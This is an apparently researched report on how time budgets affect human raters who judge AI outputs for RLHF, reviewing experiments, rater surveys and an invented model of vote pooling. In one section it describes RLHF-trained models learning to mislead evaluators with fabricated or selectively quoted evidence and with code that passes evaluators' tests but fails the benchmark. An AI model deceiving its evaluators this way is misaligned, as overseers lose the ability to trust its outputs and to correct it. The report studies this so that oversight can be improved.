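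The courts have not resolved much either. Workers suing Mercor in Texas allege that it monitored their screens and deducted hours before paying them. If so, some hourly pay works more like capped pay. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims in California over unpaid wages and expenses, but denied breaking the law. The judge had not given final approval by 17 November 2026.

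### How far the workers' accounts generalize

The six current contractors who spoke to Alba are a tiny part of this workforce. According to one estimate in The Nation (2025), Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 AI contract workers. Scale AI's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), which reports a study the company commissioned from Oxford Economics, puts the number of data annotation "earning opportunities" in the United States at nearly 200,000 in 2024. The survey had 160 respondents, fewer than one for every thousand of those opportunities.

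The main difficulty is how respondents were recruited, rather than how few there were. About 110 respondents had AETs, and if they were a random sample, their answers would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. But AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited people through social media and worker networks, after testing the questions on union members, and people with complaints are more likely to answer such a survey. If raters who find their AETs too short were three times as likely to respond as the others, and 55% of respondents said their AETs were too short, the true share would be about 29%, which is less than half of raters but would still mean a lot of hurried ratings.

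Reports can also understate time pressure, because many workers have signed nondisclosure agreements or fear losing their jobs if they speak, and a survey of current workers misses those who quit because of the pace. We can't tell whether this bias is larger than the opposite one. On discussion boards, Time found a wide range of experiences with annotation work, including many positive ones.

The accounts are good evidence that some raters get a few minutes per item, especially for Google's chatbot in 2023, where several workers and a set of documents agree. But they are poor evidence of the typical time limit across the industry, and even weaker evidence of the limits at other AI developers, about which workers have published far fewer figures. The companies' timers already record how long each item takes, so the companies could answer the question by publishing those times together with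 the length of the responses.

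## What has been measured when people judge AI outputs against the clock?

A company's timer can show how long a rating took, but not whether the rating was right. Researchers can measure both by having people judge outputs that the researchers have already checked. Most of the studies below that did this either gave everyone the same time limit or set no limit, so they measured how well people judged but not how much time pressure affected their judgment.

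### Three minutes for a question, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments of a model's outputs before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. An evaluator reading 240 words a minute could get through about a fifth of a passage in that time, so most had to search for the relevant lines or trust the argument.

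In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the code.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and kept 35 after a practice round, dropping those who made too many mistakes or agreed blindly with the model. To judge programs, they kept 10 of 20 students, all experienced in Python. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. No evaluator judged the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

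The reading model went through RLHF in two versions. One used a reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The false-positive rate rose sharply every time:

| Task and reward | False positives before RLHF | False positives after | All errors before | All errors after |
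|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators were right less than half the time. Some of their errors came from indecision, because Wen and colleagues counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection even when the model was right.

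The models themselves barely improved at either task. That makes it possible to work out roughly whether evaluators had just become more lenient. Approval is the share of outputs that evaluators accepted, right or wrong. If the share of right outputs stayed the same, half the sum of the changes in approval and errors gives the change in wrong outputs accepted. Half the difference gives the change in right outputs accepted. In percentage points of all outputs:

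| Task and reward | Approval | Errors | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | +15.6 | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | +7.4 | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Programs | +14.3 | +14.4 | +14.4 | −0.1 |

Evaluators accepted many more wrong outputs and hardly any more right ones, so their discrimination fell.

Evaluators' accuracy fell because RLHF had changed the outputs. Before RLHF, the reading-comprehension model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or self-contradictory. Afterward they were more consistent, and their fabricated or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few tests, which the programs often passed. One evaluator was fully confident in a program that passed all four of their tests but only 26.8% of the tests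 in the original benchmark.

Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so the percentages can't serve as estimates for the systems that raters judge in 2026.

### Was the clock to blame?

Wen and colleagues never varied the time. The limit may well have mattered, since readers used up their three minutes and programmers averaged 540 seconds out of 600 before RLHF and 558 after. But two very different situations would produce the same results. In this table, the three-minute figures are the published ones for the task-specific reward, and the unlimited ones are invented:

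| | 3 minutes, before RLHF | 3 minutes, after | Unlimited, before | Unlimited, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rise depends on hurry | 41% | 65% | 20% | 22% |
| Hurry adds the same amount to both | 41% | 65% | 20% | 44% |

In the first case, giving evaluators more time would remove nearly all the errors that RLHF adds. In the second, they would make fewer errors overall, but RLHF would add just as many. Distinguishing the two cases requires an experiment that varies both the model and the time allowed.

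Wen and colleagues also used the timings to argue that evaluators had tried equally hard before and after RLHF. The argument is reasonable for the programming task, since evaluators also wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. It is weaker for the reading task, where everyone ran out of time at three minutes, so their timings would be the same however hard they tried.

Rushed training ratings are an even less likely explanation. The task-specific reward model learned from evaluators who were told to do their best and had no time limit. The programming reward used no ratings and depended instead on whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Only the Chatbot Arena votes are likely to have been hasty, and Wen and colleagues suggest that such users may spend about a minute. But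 the false-positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the unhurried ratings and 23.5 with the Arena votes, so a model can apparently learn to mislead people even from ratings that were not rushed.

Another test suggests that the time limit alone does not explain evaluators' errors. Wen and colleagues trained models using the known answers as the reward, then had people judge the models' answers to a random 160 of the original 250 questions. False positives rose far less than with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, though, this training did not improve the models' arguments, which left many evaluators unsure. Since "unsure" counted as a rejection, the lower false-positive rate may partly reflect poor arguments rather than better judgment.

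People can also be swayed by a convincing explanation when they have no deadline. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course, and showed them GPT-4o's prediction. Some also saw an explanation, which appeared word by word, and they could not answer until it was complete. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate. More time might not have helped, because people had only a short table of facts about each student and no passage or program to check.

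### Ninety seconds with two arguments

Wen and colleagues cite *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) as a precedent for their three-minute limit, but the judges in that study had 90 seconds. The 194 judges chose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 words. Some saw only the story, some also saw short extracts supporting each answer, and some saw the extracts and an argument for each answer. Freelance writers wrote the arguments, which stood in for explanations an AI system might one day give.

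Judges did best with the extracts alone and worst with only the story. The arguments didn't help, even though most judges who saw everything had time left. The median time for that group was 57 seconds out of 90. At an ordinary pace, it would take the full 90 seconds to read two arguments of maximum length and an average set of extracts, about 370 words in total. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, which is sensible because one of every pair defends a wrong answer.

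Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counterarguments. Judges still did about as well without arguments as with them.

In a pilot for the first experiment, Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit and found "virtually no difference" in performance between 60 and 120 seconds. People were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. These results are weak evidence that time doesn't matter, because at 240 words a minute, doubling the limit from 60 to 120 seconds only raises the share of the story a judge could read from about 5% to 10%. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that 120 seconds may have been too short. The limits also changed between pilot rounds, so any other change between rounds could have hidden an effect.

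The pay gave people another reason not to use extra time. Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer. Parrish and colleagues estimated that someone who was right 65% of the time and spent 90 seconds on each question would make $16.40 an hour, or about 27 cents a minute. If more questions were waiting, another 30 seconds on a question would cost that person 14 cents in lost earnings, so it would have to raise the chance of being right by about 34 percentage points to break even. Few people can expect to gain that much from half a minute with a long story, so most earned more by answering and moving on, like many raters paid by the item.

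### Experiments that changed the time

Researchers have to assign people different time limits to find out what a deadline does. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) did this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and a set of rules for treating it. On some puzzles, an AI system also recommended a medicine and gave a reason, either before people chose or after they made a first choice.

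In the main experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either without timers or with two, one for the whole session and one meant to hurry them through each puzzle. With the timers, people relied too much on AI recommendations that came first. They followed the AI's mistakes more often than people with other kinds of help did, and they answered those puzzles faster. The researchers found no such difference without the timers.

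This is closer to a rater's problem than most of the evidence on persuasion, because the rules on the screen were enough to show everyone that a recommendation was wrong. People under time pressure used those rules less. Swaroop and colleagues attribute this to anchoring on the recommendation, but someone who accepts claims by default and runs out of time to check them would make the same mistake. The measure counts only wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether people became worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones or more willing to accept any recommendation.

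An earlier experiment with 159 people suggests that people can keep hurrying after a time limit is removed. Participants worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers on in every other block. Their behavior changed when the timers were first introduced, but stayed much the same after the timers were removed. A rater who gets used to a fast project might keep up that pace on a slower one. But participants also had more practice with the puzzles by the later blocks, which could have hidden some of the timers' effect.

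Swaroop and colleagues review two related results. Rastogi and colleagues found that giving people more time reduced anchoring on an AI system's recommendation. Cao and colleagues found that when people made their own choice before seeing the AI's, time pressure could raise or lower their reliance on the AI, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. Under time pressure, someone who has already reached an answer can save just as much time by keeping it as by accepting the AI's.

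A newer experiment gave people ten minutes or 30. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play a city council member and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer over polluted water. They had seven documents of uneven reliability. Some could also question a chatbot about the documents, during the first third of the time, the last third or throughout. Essays earned points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for assessing their trustworthiness, and lost points for errors:

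| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Twenty extra minutes helped people who had started by themselves much more than people who had started with the chatbot. With more time, the first group added about two arguments that the chatbot had not given them, and the second group added almost none. In the abstract, Zhi and colleagues make the stronger claim that early access "impaired" essays when time was ample. The scores point that way, but none of the individual differences between the 30-minute groups was significant, and in their results they call it a trend.

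If the same holds for rating, extra time would help people less if they read the AI's answer before forming a view. The experiment can't establish that, because nobody had to judge whether the chatbot was right. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their own testing where it misrepresented a document, so people may have lost little accuracy by trusting it.

Its results on judging the documents are more relevant. Averaged across the four kinds of access, people with ten minutes correctly classified about 35% of the documents for relevance, trustworthiness and stance, compared with 43% for people with 30 minutes. Unread documents counted as wrong, so some of that gain may come from reading more documents rather than judging them better. People also judged whether eight statements about the evidence were right or wrong, and the longer limit raised their average score from 51% to 57%. They answered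 after the essay was finished, so better memory could also explain this improvement.

### Re-reading, slow reading and agreement

Other researchers have recorded how long people choose to take. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) followed 300 people doing a standard RLHF rating task, in which they read a prompt and two responses and picked the more helpful one. The text was blurry except where people pointed the mouse, so the mouse's position showed what they were reading. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, with no time limit.

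People who agreed with each other more often went back over a response (p = .001), while people who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two responses (p = .002). Those who disagreed also read the responses more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. Each pair of responses averaged 272 words in total, so the difference is about six seconds in a minute and a half of reading.

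The first result could be a reason to give raters time to look again, and the second a reason to hurry them. But looking again often seems to have been a final check. In three quarters of the cases where people re-read anything, they returned last to the response they went on to choose. People who moved back and forth were probably still undecided.

Raters also left parts of the responses unread, especially near the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. So even with no deadline, raters may miss an error in the last paragraph. Raters who agreed and raters who disagreed read about the same share of the words, which de Langis and colleagues take as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the ratings.

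That conclusion depends on treating agreement as a sign of quality. These pairs had no right answer, and three people who all prefer the longer response will agree without checking anything. If time pressure makes people rely on the same cue, it could raise agreement while making the ratings worse.

Speed was also a poor guide to agreement in a project on tweets. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The tweets came from people, not an AI system, but the logs cover months of repetitive work, which short experiments can't.

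The students sped up from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the biggest gain in speed came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and the biggest loss of agreement came between the fourth and fifth, after the speed had leveled off. The students also took about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they didn't.

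Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that losing interest made the students faster and less consistent. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, as people do when they stop paying attention. The last batches also fell near the end of the semester, when students have other work. If boredom was the cause, more time would not have helped much.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when they all labeled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think this is because people working at the same time are in a similar state of mind. But 0.98 is very high for a task in which the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. A simpler explanation is that the students, who were supposed to work independently, sometimes sat together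 and talked about the tweets. The long gaps were also concentrated in the later batches, so a loss of interest may explain some of the difference.

### Why slow judgments can look worse

People slow down when an item is hard, and they also make more mistakes on it and disagree about it more. Slow judgments can therefore look worse than fast ones even if taking longer always helps. Suppose a rater judges 100 easy items and 100 hard ones:

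| | Judged in 1 minute | Judged in 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard items | 11 of 20 right (55%) | 52 of 80 right (65%) |
| All items | 83 of 100 right (83%) | 71 of 100 right (71%) |

In this invented example, two more minutes make the rater more accurate on both kinds of item. Yet the fast judgments are right 83% of the time and the slow ones only 71%, because the rater spends the extra minutes mostly on hard items. Limiting every item to one minute would lower overall accuracy from 77% to 72.5%, because the rater would get 90% of the easy items right but only 55% of the hard ones. A manager who saw only the bottom row might expect the limit to raise accuracy to 83%.

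Something like this seems to have happened in a study by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* People predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI system's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The 283 people in the analysis could take as long as they liked. Those who gave the final answer in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds.

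This is probably because people took only about half as long when the AI agreed with them. Their first answers were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the two would agree in about 57% of cases, and both would be right in 84% of those. When they disagreed, I estimate from how often people switched to the AI's answer that they ended up right about 55% of the time.

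| | Share of cases | Final answer right | Time on the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agrees with the first answer | 57% | 84% | Shorter |
| AI disagrees with the first answer | 43% | 55% | About twice as long |

Together these figures imply that 71.6% of final answers were right, close to the 72.3% that Spillner and colleagues report. Quick final answers would therefore be more accurate than slow ones even if time itself had no effect. Consistent with this explanation, the time people took over their *first* answer, before they saw the AI's, was almost unrelated to accuracy.

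People gave the fast answers without reading much. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the AI's explanations, telling people to pick the wrong answer to show that they had read it, and 87% missed it. In all of those cases, the AI had agreed with the person's first answer. People who check an explanation only when it surprises them will save time and usually be right, but they will miss mistakes they share with the AI.

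Differences between people can also hide the effect of time. Parrish and colleagues found no correlation between judges' average time and their accuracy, but this could be because some judges are accurate through slow, careful work and others are skilled enough to be accurate quickly. Working faster than other people is also different from being told to hurry.

Comparing different raters on the same item would remove only some of this confusion. A question about blood pressure drugs is easy for a cardiologist and hard for a teacher, so their times would still partly reflect how hard each found it. Only a time limit that researchers assign at random is unrelated to both the item and the person. In the studies where people chose their own times, the slow judgments that a shorter limit would cut off are often the ones people were least sure about, and researchers can't tell from the accuracy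 of those judgments how much worse they would be with less time.

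## How closely do laboratory distraction and deadlines resemble a rater's time budget?

Few experiments have varied how long people get to judge AI outputs. Anyone who wants to know what a time budget does to raters therefore has to rely partly on the persuasion experiments, and the differences between the two settings don't all point the same way:

| Feature | Typical experiment | Typical rater | A rater's scrutiny should be |
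|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | A recording plays once | Can re-read and skip | Better |
| What runs short | Attention | Minutes | Better for the same minutes |
| Outside sources | None | A quick web search | Better, if time allows |
| Question | Do you agree? | Which answer is better? | Probably better |
| Material | One message | Often two responses | Better, unless a cue misleads |
| Pay | The same at any speed | Often rewards speed | Worse |
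| Practice | Almost none | Hundreds of items | Better or worse |
| Fatigue | One short session | Hours of work | Worse, if it changes |
| Expertise | Students on a campus issue | Anything from none to a profession | Better on familiar topics |

### Short of minutes, with attention to spare

A student listening to a tape hears each argument only once, while a rater can stop and reread. In the rating task that de Langis and colleagues recorded, people returned to some part of the text in 54% of trials. Being able to reread should help raters scrutinize arguments better than the experiments with recorded speech suggest. The scanner experiment is a closer match because it used a printed text.

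A student who has to count flashing Xs has time but not enough attention, while a rater with too few minutes can give full attention to part of the text. Nobody has shown that a short time budget stops people from combining their judgments of separate claims, as a loud conversation seemed to do in Albarracín and Wyer's first experiment. A hurried rater may combine three facts well but never reach the fourth. Still, a rater who must keep six guidelines in mind and plan a written justification while reading has something like a second task.

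The experiments also gave people no way to check a claim. A student who heard that grades had risen by 31% could only decide whether to believe it. A rater who can search the web may catch a false figure that thought alone would not expose, but each search uses part of the time budget.

Raters also answer a different question. A student can recognize a good argument for higher tuition and still oppose paying more, but raters have to say which answer is better. Every item therefore directs them to look for quality, and their own stake in the topic matters less. That should help, but quality covers tone and layout as well as truth, and some of these take longer to judge than others. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters generally spent more time on qualities such as accuracy and completeness than on presentation. Some of that time may have gone into identifying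 specific problems, which raters had to do whenever they gave a low rating. Still, a rater who runs short of time can easily judge the style carefully but only guess about the facts.

### Two responses side by side

Seeing two responses together can make a flaw easier to spot, because one may contradict the other or include something the other left out. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by having 51 lawyers judge legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to three levels of quality. For some tasks the lawyers compared the documents in pairs, and for others they scored each one against criteria written by legal experts.

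The comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and the scores 54.2%. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7 for scoring. The scoring sheet didn't help these lawyers, though a sheet that adds up separate judgments should help people under pressure if they struggle to do the adding themselves. But nobody was distracting the lawyers, and the criteria may have been a poor fit for the differences between the documents.

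However, the document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the worse document in 300 pairs with a new version longer than the better one, and had 12 of the lawyers judge the pairs again. The better document's share of choices fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Some of length's influence may be justified. Thoroughness is part of good legal work, and the new versions may have improved in ways other than length, so Yang and colleagues don't treat the whole drop as bias. But when versions are viewed side by side, a difference in length is apparently at least as easy to see as a difference in substance.

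The lawyers were not short of time either, since the instructions allowed up to 20 minutes per judgment. The published differences in length suggest that the three documents for each task totaled very roughly 4,500 words. Reading them once at 240 words a minute would take about 19 minutes, but three comparisons at the median pace took less than six, so many of the lawyers must have skimmed. Slower comparisons matched the intended order more often than faster ones (70.8% against 64.9%), but the lawyers chose their own pace, so the extra time may not be the reason.

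Lawyers with three years of practice or less matched the intended order in 74.6% of comparisons, and those with 20 years or more in only 55.7%. The groups were small, with three lawyers in one and seven in the other, and the gap may not mean that the senior lawyers had worse judgment. Because longer almost always meant "better" in the original pairs, a lawyer who ignored length would have matched the intended order less often. Richter and colleagues' experiments, in which background knowledge seemed to protect people from interruption, give more reason to expect experts to cope with hurry.

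### What better pay can buy

Raters who lose money by working slowly have a reason to hurry that most students in experiments don't. Removing that reason should help, but higher pay does not necessarily lead to better judgment. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) raised the stakes on a set of reasoning problems a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. The 1,236 college students in Nairobi who took part spent 40% longer on their answers but did only slightly better, if at all. The largest gains came from relying less on intuition.

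The problems tested for well-known errors such as anchoring, which people often make because they don't know a better method. Higher pay could help more when a rater needs only another five minutes to find the mistake, but a rater under a hard time limit can't spend 40% longer, whatever the pay.

Threatening to reject poor work may not improve it either. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 1,134 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to stricter or looser standards for accepting their work. Workers didn't become more accurate under a stricter standard, but those who fell below it tended to leave. A strict standard may therefore make ratings more accurate on average by changing who does the rating.

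### The hundredth item

Laboratory sessions are usually too short to tire anyone, whereas raters may work for hours or months. Hata and colleagues also looked for decline in about nine million descriptions, answers and checks that workers had produced for pictures. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy in describing pictures fell only from 97.9% to 96.6% between the start and end of their work. Agreement with the majority on checking tasks rose from 88.1% to 89.0%. The workers also got faster, so practice can save time with little loss of accuracy.

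But a description task took about four minutes and had a limit of two and a half hours, so these workers were not short of time, and anyone who got bored could quit. The students who labeled Setswana tweets did become less consistent over the months. Abdulmumin and colleagues found almost the same agreement on short and long tweets, which makes it less likely that the later tweets were just harder.

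Evidence on the effects of tiredness within a day conflicts. In *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2018) found that stock analysts' earnings forecasts were less accurate the more forecasts they had already issued that day. Later forecasts also stayed closer to the consensus and more often repeated the analyst's previous number, as if analysts were using these figures in place of new analysis. But Hirshleifer and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, that analysts start with the companies they know best.

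Grading order is less of a problem in the 30 million grading records that Pei, Wang and Li (2023) analyzed, because the university's software sorted students by surname. Assignments graded later got lower marks, harsher comments and more complaints. According to The Hechinger Report, the few instructors who graded from Z to A gave lower marks to students at the start of the alphabet, so the effect seems to come from position in the pile rather than surname. Much of it could be graders becoming more severe as they work. In a side-by-side choice, that severity would count against both responses equally.

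*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), the most carefully planned of these studies, found no effect of fatigue in calls to a Swedish medical advice line. The researchers predicted in advance that tired nurses would fall back on their own most common urgency rating or choose a higher one to be safe. Calls reached the nurses on duty roughly at random, and overlapping shifts let the researchers compare fresh and tired nurses at the same time of day. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. The study doesn't show whether the nurses' ratings were correct, but it counts against the idea that tired professionals generally switch to shortcuts.

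*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) also found that judges who picked the more human-looking of two texts made nearly the same choices early and late in a session. However, their choices were split almost evenly throughout, so they had little accuracy to lose. On this evidence, a long day probably harms scrutiny less than a short time budget does, though months of dull work may have a different effect.

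### When more raters don't help

AI companies can have several people rate the same item and take the majority view. Whether this repairs the damage from hurry depends on how hurry changes the raters' choices, which an invented model can illustrate. Suppose one of two responses is better, and a rater chooses it with probability

P(choose the better response) = σ(q·ΔQ + c·ΔC)

where ΔQ is how much better it is and ΔC is how much more of a cue it has, such as length or a confident tone. The weights q and c measure how strongly the rater responds to quality and to the cue. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%.

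The interesting case is a pair in which the better response has less of the cue, so that ΔQ = 1 and ΔC = −1. With weights of 2 and 0.5, a rater gets it right with probability σ(1.5), or 82%. Here are that rater and three hurried ones, with every weight invented:

| Rater | q | c | One rater right | Majority of 9 right | Majority of 99 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 2 | 0.5 | 82% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
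| Responds less to both | 0.5 | 0.125 | 59% | 72% | 97% |
| Responds less to quality | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Responds less to quality and more to the cue | 0.5 | 0.8 | 43% | 32% | 7% |

Extra votes correct much of the error when hurrying only makes people less consistent, as in the second row. In the last row, the cue influences votes more than quality does, so extra votes make the wrong result more certain.

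This can happen even if the cue weight doesn't rise. In the third row, c is the same as for the unhurried rater, and the vote is still no better than a coin toss. The evidence that hurried people rely *more* on cues is mixed, but the warning only requires the response to quality to fall as low as the response to the cue.

A company could easily miss the problem. Suppose the better response also has more of the cue in 80% of pairs. The rater in the last row would then be right 71% of the time overall, and a majority of nine such raters would be right 84% of the time. The company would see overall accuracy rise with pooling, even though accuracy had fallen from 43% to 32% on the pairs where the cue was misleading.

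In Yang and colleagues' results, individual lawyers were right about two thirds of the time, but pooling their comparisons put the best level of document above the worst in 97% of tasks. Yang and colleagues explain that pooling works if judges favor the better output on average in each pair and judge independently enough. The first condition may have failed once the worse document was longer. Treating length as the cue and fitting the model to the drop from 70.3% to 43.7% gives weights of about 0.3 for quality and 0.56 for length. This fit assumes that only length changed, and with only 12 lawyers, the true share behind the 43.7% could still be above half.

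### Ratings that shape the next message

In laboratory studies, the experimenter writes the messages in advance, so one student's answer doesn't affect what the next student reads. With RLHF, earlier ratings help shape the answers that later raters see.

If raters choose as in the invented model, a reward model fitted to enough of their choices will score a response at roughly q times its quality plus c times its cue. Suppose correcting an error adds one unit of quality and padding the answer adds one unit of the cue, and training can do either. With the unhurried rater's weights, the correction adds 2 points to the score and the padding adds 0.5, but with the weights in the last row of the table, the correction adds 0.5 and the padding 0.8. Padding may also be easier to learn than accuracy, so it could become more common even when raters give it little weight.

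Padding also uses up the time budget, because the next raters have longer answers to check in the same number of minutes. They may then respond even less to quality, in which case the following round of training would favor padding more.

This loop has limits. Once every response is long, length no longer distinguishes them, so raters have to choose on some other basis. That limit may be weak, because a larger difference in length didn't make the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study reliably more likely to choose the longer document. If a response only has to be slightly longer than the alternative, a little more padding always helps. Developers can also limit the loop by subtracting points for length or using rewards that don't depend on raters, such as whether a program passes its tests.

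No one seems to have trained otherwise identical models on hurried and unhurried ratings, so how much hurry contributes to this loop is unknown. Other causes are possible, since Wen and colleagues' models became more misleading even when the ratings behind the reward had no time limit.

### How far to trust the comparison

The analogy gives reason to worry about hurried raters, because time pressure tended to make people respond less to the quality of arguments and led participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study to follow more of an AI system's mistakes. Unlike those people, raters can re-read and search, but both take minutes, so these advantages shrink as the time budget does.

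The resemblance is too loose to predict error rates. The scanner and speech experiments found widely different amounts of harm from a given loss of time, so a company can't use either to predict what will happen when it cuts a rater's budget from ten minutes to three. There is also no fixed way to convert a gap in agreement into a share of wrong answers accepted. The laboratory results are more useful for deciding what to check, such as whether raters favor the longer answer when it is wrong.

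### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would randomly assign working raters two, five or fifteen minutes per item, with their usual kind of item and usual pay. Each item would be a pair of responses, and the researchers would plant an error in one so that they knew which was better. The flawed response would have more of the cue in half of the pairs and less in the other half. Some errors should be visible at a glance and others only after a search or a calculation, since hurry may affect only the second kind.

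Length is hard to test as a cue because longer responses also take longer to read. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a study of how people detect errors in AI answers of different lengths, could not separate the effect of length from that of reading time. Its recommendations include limiting response time or recording how long people spend on each answer. Researchers could also include a cue that adds almost no reading time, such as a more confident tone.

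Time limits shouldn't change from one item to the next. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people judged cases with an AI system's help in either 10 or 25 seconds, and the researchers kept the limit constant for five trials at a time because rapid switching could affect accuracy. Five trials may be too few, since Swaroop and colleagues' participants kept working in much the same way after the timers were removed. Giving each rater a single limit for the whole experiment would avoid the problem.

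The researchers could then estimate q and c at each limit. Suppose that a short limit lowered q from 2 to 0.5 and raised c from 0.5 to 0.8, as in the invented example. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the change in c, the cue weight, they would need about 2,700 judgments across two limits, or 30 from each of 90 raters. The real number would be higher, because judgments by the same rater or of the same pair tend to be alike. At an average of five minutes each, 2,700 judgments would take 225 hours, slightly less than the 242 hours that Yang and colleagues' lawyers spent on theirs.

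If the weights barely changed between five minutes and fifteen, longer budgets would waste money. If the weight on quality fell close to the weight on the cue, the company would need to allow more time or show raters shorter responses, because extra votes would not help. To test the training loop, the researchers could fit one reward model to the two-minute ratings and another to the fifteen-minute ratings, train a copy of the same model with each, and ask experts with no deadline to check the two copies' answers.
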